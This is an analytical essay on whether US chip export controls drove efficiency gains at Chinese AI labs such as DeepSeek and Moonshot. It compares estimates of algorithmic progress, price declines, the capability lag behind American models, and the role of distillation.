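### Slow service and rationing

Users noticed the shortage soon after K2's release, and Moonshot posted that the model was painfully slow. Mint reported that summer that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common among Chinese services, and cited a report in The Information that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid them. Mint attributed these problems to the United States stopping sales of the H20 that April. The best-funded Chinese laboratories, it said, could still train models on a scale comparable with Western ones, but had lost their best chip for answering users.

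A year later the same thing happened with K3. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because demand was close to its capacity (The Korea Times, *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints*, 2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the company split its membership into one plan for general use and one for programming to spread the load. Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot did not use a low price to win customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and contrasts it with R1's discount. A high price also keeps demand down, although Moonshot may simply have charged what a strong model could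 earn.

Without its compute savings, Moonshot's chips would have served even fewer people, so the pause does not show that those savings failed. But two years of work on serving models more efficiently did not remove the limit, because a better model brought in more users and needed more compute for each.

The shortage was also uneven. Mint pointed out that Alibaba, unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, had a large cloud business to run its models on. In the week that Moonshot closed its subscriptions, Tencent extended the free trial of its Hy3 model, so it either had chips to spare or thought new users were worth the computing power. If more scarcity simply led to more invention, Moonshot should have been far more inventive than Alibaba, but the record of linear attention doesn't clearly show that.

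### Open release and other people's chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the parameters of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Mint presented this as a way around the shortage. A company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips can let a host in New York or anywhere else serve its model. The developer gains reputation and many users without supplying the compute, but gives up much of the revenue.

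K3's launch is a poor test of the argument. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and closed subscriptions on 19 July, but it did not publish the parameters until 26 July, so nobody else could host K3 for the first ten days. Outside hosts also need a lot of hardware, since Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 linked chips.

Scarce chips can't be the only reason Chinese developers release open models. Alibaba, which has its own cloud, released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces government support for open source through successive Chinese plans going back to 2015, years before the chip controls. Open models also attract outside developers, who build on and improve them.

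Whatever the motive, open release helps only because it moves the work of serving a model from a country with a chip shortage to one without. Under a worldwide cap on chip output, every country would have a shortage, so open release would save no chips.

### Chinese research before and after the controls

Jin and colleagues looked for a shift towards efficiency among Chinese researchers as a whole, which can't be judged from individual companies. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted online from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "efficient inference" and "GPU-hours", and sorted the papers into six topics, including training compute, memory and running models on small devices. China's output on these topics rose relative to America's after the controls of October 2022.

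Jin and colleagues subtract the number of American efficiency papers from the number of Chinese ones and compare the result with the same gap in the third quarter of 2022. This does not distinguish a shift towards efficiency from general growth in Chinese AI research. For example, each country might have published 100 efficiency papers in the starting quarter, a tenth of its AI papers. If China's AI research then doubled and America's grew by half, with efficiency still a tenth of both, the measure would rise from 0 to 50. They report that China has become the world's largest publisher of AI research. Their data also begin only three quarters before the controls, which is too short a time to tell whether the gap was already widening.

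In their other test, the researchers counted how often developers copied AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four US policy announcements. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. But the researchers told the two groups apart by time of day, and counted all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the clock is universal time, as is usual for GitHub, that includes Europe's working day and the American evening. One of the announcements came on 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek's release of V3 later that month could have increased copying on its own. Copying a language model's code also doesn't show that a developer has found a way to save compute.

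Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their study does not isolate the effect of the export controls. A stronger test would compare the share of each country's research devoted to efficiency over several years before and after October 2022, and would separate laboratories that were short of chips from those that were not.

### The failures nobody publishes

Counting published successes also overstates how reliably a chip shortage produces savings. DeepSeek and Moonshot attract attention because their models did well. A company that ran short of chips, looked for savings and found none probably published nothing, and may no longer exist. Even at successful companies, engineers mostly write up the methods that worked. DeepSeek's report on a logarithmic number format that it tried and dropped is a rare exception.

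American laboratories, however, publish fewer of their methods than Moonshot or DeepSeek do, so comparing papers overstates how inventive the Chinese companies are relative to their American rivals, though by an unknown amount.

The effect of a cap may depend less on the typical developer's chance of success than on the best developer's results. Once one developer invents a method and shares it, others can use it, and Moonshot released its Muon code for anyone to use. If one of twenty companies under a worldwide cap found a way to save a lot of computing power and published it, the other nineteen would have it within months.

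## Efficiency gains at American developers, which had far more chips

American developers pay heavily for chips, but no government has stopped them from buying the best ones. Their record therefore roughly shows how fast efficiency improves without export controls. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were learning to do more with each FLOP at about the same pace as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the controls can explain little of the Chinese companies' efficiency gains.

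Companies with plenty of chips still have reason to save compute. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he writes that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less compute. He puts most of these gains at around 1.2-fold, some at about twofold, and an occasional one at tenfold.

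A 1.2-fold efficiency gain cuts the cost of a training run by a sixth, which saves about $170 million on a billion-dollar run and less than $1 million on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. In the theory of directed technical change, a large supply of an input raises what inventors can earn by improving it, so the companies with the most chips also have a strong incentive to use them efficiently.

### Threefold a year from 2012 to 2023

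The eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* comes from 231 models that researchers had scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The paper fits their scores to a formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, where $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

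It then assumes that each year of better methods has the same effect as giving the model more parameters and more data. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 21 months and effective data every 14, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

That is also the paper's preferred estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, with a central estimate of 2.7. Researchers usually round this to three. Nearly all of the period came before October 2022, so the chip controls caused almost none of this improvement.

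The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency if extended from 2014 to 2023, a period when physical compute grew about a millionfold. No two models in the data show a saving close to 22,000-fold, and some recent methods would probably do little for a very small model.

The gains also came unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the improvement it measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM is a design that reads text one token after another. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, on which most of today's language models build, in 2017. Most of the rest came from a 2022 finding by DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. DeepMind had to train many models of different sizes to establish this, which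 a developer short of chips could hardly have done.

Much of the progress came in two steps. The record of Chinese developers under the controls covers only three or four years, so it may include such a step or miss one.

### Later estimates of 6, 16 and 60 times a year

More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. The research institute Epoch AI carried out the work with researchers at Google DeepMind, which paid for it. They then related the capability $C$ of a model to its training compute $F$:

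$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by

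$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because $k$ is so uncertain. The second Llama generation gives a rate of about 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The less extra compute seems to have helped, the more of the observed progress the formula attributes to better methods. Each estimate uses only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, though they found no good reason to exclude it.

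MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows a different set of models. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability on a public index, the analysis takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their training compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year.

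| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Amodei, a guess | The cost curve for training at AI companies | about 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The models with the best methods at each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
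| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach a level already known | 16- to 60-fold |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest figure leaves out post-training, which has become a much larger source of capability since 2023. A model that has learned to reason at length can reach a given score after a smaller training run because it uses more compute to answer each question. An estimate based on training compute reflects the smaller training run but leaves out the extra compute used to answer questions.

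Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which models are included. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows that the level is reachable, can read what others have published, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained this last way, because their compute totals leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Including them would make the developer catching up look more efficient than it was.

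Newer models may also do well partly because their developers tuned them to the popular tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found signs of this in six of the nine widely used benchmarks it checked, although models from different years also differ in other ways. This would make progress look faster than it was in any estimate that relies on benchmarks, and MIRI's relies on them entirely.

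The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide. MIRI's analyst doesn't fully believe it either, and expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an interval from 2 to 200. But threefold a year is probably too low for a developer that is catching up. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the sixfold estimate with Ho, agreed with this in an online exchange about MIRI's analysis. Chinese developers have mostly been catching up, so a fair comparison for them is a rate above the historical one.

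### Cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic

American companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, so most evidence about particular models comes from prices and the companies' own claims. Amodei points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about a tenth as much. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The Times that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year.

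Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports a similar claim by Anthropic in 2026, that Claude Opus 5.5 performs like the company's larger Claude Fable 5.1 on much of the work people give it. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 5. The performance comparison is Anthropic's own, and the lower price may partly reflect a smaller profit margin.

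These efficiency gains have not reduced what the companies spend on training. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research that found the cost of training the leading language models rose about 3.5-fold a year from 2020. Amodei expects the pattern to continue, because smarter models are so valuable that companies immediately put any savings into training them. DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same with V4 and K3, which suggests that this practice has little to do with how many chips a company has.

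### Falling prices for the same test score

Epoch AI has made the broadest measurement of prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. After a year, about 8% ($0.53^4$) of the original cost is left, roughly a 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the same rate for the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the figures before 2023 are extrapolated.

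The price in their main example fell much faster than the average. At the start of 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at about 725-fold, which is more than 80-fold a year.

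The age of the capability probably explains the difference. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of matching a new best score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost about 75-fold, and the second less than fivefold. Epoch AI's researchers suggest that a company can charge extra for an ability nobody else offers until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute needed for each answer fell by less than the price.

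Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price per token, so the cost includes the far greater number of tokens that reasoning models write. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models.

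Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open models, which any hosting company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This matches the 2012–2023 rate for training, although it measures the cost of answers and comes from a different period. Without the correction for hardware and competition, American efficiency would look two or three times better than it was.

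They found the same difference between new and old capabilities as Epoch AI did. Models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores became 31 times cheaper in a year, while those in the lowest band became only 1.7 times cheaper.

### Whether completed tasks are getting cheaper

The price per token fell more slowly across the whole market. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability and compared models of equal quality from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A customer who kept the same model would have saved only about 7% a year, because nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price.

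A 40% fall in a year cuts token prices by a factor of about 1.7, far less than 13. Roodman tracked only the cheapest way to reach each score, whereas Zhu's index covers every benchmarked model on sale, including many that few customers would choose today. In a smaller sample of 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about sevenfold a year, and over 20-fold when models were weighted by usage.

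A lower price per token does not necessarily make a finished task cheaper, since newer models often use more tokens. Zhu reported a result for the price per completed task in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in November 2026. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. The corrected analysis cannot show whether the price per task rose or fell, and it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest routes. It therefore does not contradict Roodman's figures, which, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, account for the tokens that models used and show that the cost of reaching a fixed test score is still falling.

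Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with spending more on each answer.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do leave out this cost. He estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they used per task grew about 100,000-fold. If models used every parameter to process every token, the computation per task would have grown 400-million-fold, but the real figure is smaller because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that costs rose because the tasks got longer. It estimates that, on the longest tasks a leading model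 can complete with a 50% success rate, the model costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and finds that this share has not risen as models improved.

Ord and Redwood Research compare tasks of growing length, so they can both be right while the cost of any one task keeps falling. A fixed task is the better measure for a comparison with Chinese developers, because it shows how much less compute the same result needs.

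### The chip and memory shortages of 2025 and 2026

American developers also faced shortages of chips and memory in 2025 and 2026. They could still get both by paying more or waiting longer, so this shortage was more like the oil shocks than the cotton blockade. If scarcity quickly leads to new methods, efficiency at American companies should have improved faster.

The price data show no sign of that. Zhu's index fell by about 55% between January and December 2025, then did not fall from January to July 2026. The interval for those seven months runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. Zhu does not connect the pause with a shortage. The index moves mainly when a developer releases a strong, cheap model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 nano in 2025, so seven months without an important release of that kind could also explain the pause.

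Prices are an imprecise measure of efficiency gains. A shortage raises the cost of running a model while better methods lower it, so prices could stay flat even if methods improved a good deal. The cheapest models may also have kept improving while the average did not, as GPT-5.6 Luna's price suggests.

Several memory-saving methods available to developers in 2026 were public before the shortage. Google's grouped-query attention, DeepSeek's latent attention and Moonshot's shared store of prompt caches all date from 2024 or earlier. An American company that adopted any of these because memory had become expensive was using a known technique.

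DeepSeek's compressed attention came out during the shortage, in April 2026. But DeepSeek was also under export controls, so the method is weak evidence of what higher prices do on their own. American laboratories may have found new methods in response to the shortage and kept them secret.

### Amodei's argument that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

A month after V3's release, Amodei argued that its training cost fit a decline that had been under way for years. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality usually fell about fourfold a year, so a model at the start of 2025 should cost a third to a quarter as much as American models of the same quality from a year before. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, about as good as they would have been with half the training compute. By those estimates, V3 could have cost an eighth as much to train as they did and still been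 on trend.

Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek had been especially short of chips. He accepted reports that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he estimated was within a factor of two or three of what the leading American companies had. He concluded that the export controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations, and credited the talent of its engineers. He considered some of the work new, especially its handling of the KV cache and its extension of mixture of experts.

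Amodei had a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend stricter export controls, which would look worse if they had made a Chinese rival more inventive. His figure of 50,000 chips was also a rumour. If the figure of about 20,000 in Yicai's 2026 account of DeepSeek's investor meeting is right, the company had considerably fewer chips than he assumed.

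He says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost 3.5 to 7 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. To check his arithmetic against the other estimates, the table shows how large a saving each rate of progress would have produced by itself. The last column applies the rates to DeepSeek's more recent claim, also reported by Yicai, that it matches American models 12 to 18 months later with a twentieth of their compute.

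| Yearly gain in efficiency | Saving after 7 to 10 months | The same, if V3 was also worse by a factor of two | Saving after 12 to 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.8 to 5.0 | 3 to 5 |
| 4-fold | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 | 4 to 8 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 to 4.5 | 5.7 to 8.9 | 6 to 15 |
| 16-fold | 5 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 16 to 64 |

With Amodei's allowance for lower quality, V3 is roughly on trend even at the historical rate of threefold a year. Without it, V3 is ahead of a threefold or fourfold trend, and on trend only if the true rate is sixfold or more. V3 scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests, but Amodei says Sonnet was still well ahead on real programming work, so whether V3 beat the trend depends a good deal on whose assessment one accepts.

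V3 also looks well ahead when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, took about ten times as much training compute by the same rule of thumb, and did worse in DeepSeek's tests. Even if efficiency improved 16-fold a year, five months would explain only about a threefold saving. But Meta had chosen not to use mixture of experts, so Llama was far behind the best available methods. Comparisons between single models can support almost any conclusion about the trend, depending on which models are chosen.

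DeepSeek's claimed twentyfold saving is a better figure to compare with the trend, because it describes the company's general position. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the trend leaves a factor of four to seven unexplained. At sixfold a year the unexplained factor is 1.4 to 3.3, and at sixteenfold hardly anything is left. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between K2 and K3 is less than the trend would give at any of these rates. On a logarithmic scale, ordinary progress therefore seems to account for somewhat more than a third of the Chinese savings under the least favourable assumptions, and for most of them under assumptions that suit a developer catching up.

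Chinese models helped to set the trend since 2023, however, so it is not wholly independent of the shortage. DeepSeek-R1 alone accounts for about a third of the drop in Zhu's price index in February 2025, and MIRI tested its result on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies could also read DeepSeek's papers, and Amodei expected them to apply any of its methods they had not already found. If the controls pushed Chinese developers to invent, some of that invention is now included in the trend that makes their gains look ordinary. The estimate for 2012 to 2023 avoids this problem almost entirely, but it leaves out the post-training methods that both countries now depend on.

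## How far Chinese models lag, and the chip rules of November 2026

If better methods fully made up for missing chips, the best Chinese models would be as good as the best American ones. They have trailed since 2023, usually by several months. This capability lag, the time one group's best models take to match another's measured capability, shows how much of the shortage better methods have not made up for. Chinese developers also narrowed the lag in ways unrelated to efficiency, by stockpiling chips, renting them abroad, using smuggled ones and training on the answers of American models.

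### Estimates of the lag, 2023 to 2026

The longest record of the lag comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released so far and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and never fell below four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

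Under this method, the lag grows by one day each day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will therefore be shorter than the average.

The measured lag also depends on which leading American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. That put it eight months behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The uncertainty range around K2.6's score is about 11 points wide, more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though some of that error is probably common to all models and matters less in comparisons.

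Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between the two groups is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag. From January to May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about seven points.

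Three organisations have estimated how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro lags. DeepSeek put the model's reasoning three to six months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on a suite of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released models. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, comparable with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

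DeepSeek and CAISI both have an interest in the answer. DeepSeek sells access to the model. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under a White House plan for AI competition and belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, looked closer to the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the count probably overstates K3's strength.

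By the end of the year the lag looked longer again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The firm had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so that gap isn't comparable with earlier ones.

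| Period | Estimate by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, day by day | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Open-weight and earlier closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4-Pro's reasoning and the best American models | 3 to 6 months |
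| April 2026 | CAISI | V4-Pro and the best public models, on a suite of benchmarks | about 8 months |
| 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Late 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

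Estimates of V4-Pro's lag range from three to eight months, depending on the method. That spread is larger than the amount the lag seems to have changed since 2025. All of these estimates compare released models, so the real lag is longer if American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do.

### How much missing hardware the lag implies

Chinese developers have had very roughly a tenth as much compute as their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Mint cites an estimate by the bank UBS that China's internet leaders had about a tenth of the capital spending of their US peers. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative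 guess.

If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor $g$ each year, a developer that trails by $L$ months has less of it than the leader by a factor of

$$g^{L/12}$$

Spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Hardware performance for the same cost doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. Together, these increase physical compute nearly fivefold a year. Multiplying by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency makes $g$ about 15 if that gain is threefold and about 30 if it is sixfold.

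| Lag | Shortfall in effective compute, if $g$ = 15 | Part of a tenfold gap made up | Shortfall, if $g$ = 30 | Part of a tenfold gap made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 3.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 5.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 8 months | 6.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 9.7-fold | almost none |

If Chinese developers lag by six months, they have made up a factor of about two or three of a tenfold gap in compute, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This estimate depends heavily on the size of the compute gap, which nobody outside the companies knows well. If the true gap is fivefold, a six-month lag means they have made up almost nothing.

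Comparisons between individual models vary much more. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147 with an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$, about 120 times as much, though that estimate is speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so the gap in compute between it and Kimi K2 Thinking reflects xAI's inefficiency more than Chinese engineering.

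### Stockpiles, rented chips and smuggled chips

Chips that outsiders failed to count may explain some of the factor of two or three. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Someone who left out both would miss about 44% of China's compute, and so would underestimate it by a factor of 1.8 and overestimate its engineers' efficiency by the same factor.

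How far this distorts the tenfold figure depends on the source. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu should be affected little, because it uses total spending on compute, which includes renting chips abroad. UBS's figure covers capital spending, which normally leaves out rent.

Stockpiles delayed the shortage. DeepSeek could draw on High-Flyer's early purchases, and Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large these stocks are. They matter most for estimating when a rule began to cause a shortage, since a company with a two-year stock will show little response for the first two years.

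### Copying and distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute by learning from American ones. The Epoch AI essay examines whether a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute could make up the difference by inventing methods faster, copying methods, or training on the stronger models' outputs.

According to the essay, poorer laboratories probably don't invent faster. They have more reason to try risky ways to improve efficiency, because a failed experiment on a huge training run costs a rich laboratory more. But testing a new method takes compute, and rich laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google produced the Transformer, the research on how models improve with scale, and the first reasoning models.

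Laboratories can copy an advance quickly once someone has shown that it is possible. Several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But the leading laboratories also adopt methods from those that copy them. Copying doesn't replace research either, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

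Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, helps the developer of the weaker model more, because it can learn from a model whose capabilities another developer has already paid to build. Epoch AI gives the results of distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA, the science test on which the price of answers fell so quickly.

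| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1's score on MATH but scored about a third lower than R1 on the other two tests. Judged on MATH alone, distillation seems to save several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the small model is weaker than R1 overall. Over a broad set of tests, the essay's author thinks the evidence weakly suggests that distillation cuts training compute several-fold. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound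 on the saving from distillation.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek-V3 trained on but far more than the roughly 4 billion that distilling R1 takes. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and the training data that could settle the matter are private.

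A several-fold saving from distillation could account for the whole factor of two or three that Chinese developers seem to have made up, leaving no efficiency gain caused by scarcity. Distillation probably explains less than that, because models learn much of their reasoning through large-scale trial and error, which takes chips. Under a worldwide cap, no laboratory would be far ahead with plentiful compute, so developers would have much less to distil from.

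### Whether efficiency replaces chips or multiplies them

Within weeks of DeepSeek's success, people disagreed about what it proved. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls might be speeding China up. It reasoned that engineers with plentiful chips feel less pressure to use them well, while those at DeepSeek could not rely on buying more chips to make a good model. It also warned that China will eventually make its own advanced chips, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods it developed without them.

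RAND replied that more efficient methods multiply the work a developer can do with whatever chips it has. If a method halves the compute needed, a company with 2,000 chips can do the work of 4,000, and one with 20,000 can do the work of 40,000. The smaller company still has a tenth of the larger one's capacity, and the larger one can use the freed compute to build a more powerful model. RAND added that scarcity limits the experiments that lead to new methods, and that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek would have found V3 harder to train with only H20 chips, which are 6.7 times slower than H100s by RAND's figures.

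One of RAND's arguments is weak. RAND said that if a lack of compute produced better methods, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. But start-ups usually lack money, staff and data too, so their failure to lead shows little about the effect of scarce chips. The Brookings argument is weaker, because it relied on one company's results and assumed that the chip shortage caused them, which is doubtful for most of V3's savings.

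If efficiency fully replaced missing chips, the lag would be close to zero. If both sides used equally good methods and China had a tenth of the compute, the lag would be about ten months with $g$ at 15 and about eight with $g$ at 30. Most estimates since 2025 fall between four and eight months. Chinese developers have therefore done better than multiplying compute by efficiency would predict, but the lag is still closer to what RAND's position implies than to what Brookings' does. Distillation could explain why the lag is shorter than predicted.

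Measured in index points, the gap between Chinese and American models has not closed, although the points may not be equal steps of capability. The lag in months fell from 14 to about half that while the controls were in force, which seems at first to support Brookings. But American models hardly improved in those 14 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored only about four points more than GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data, so the Chinese model that passed GPT-4 in May 2024 was probably only a few points behind the best American one. In 2026, the four-month lag of open-weight models amounted to eight points.

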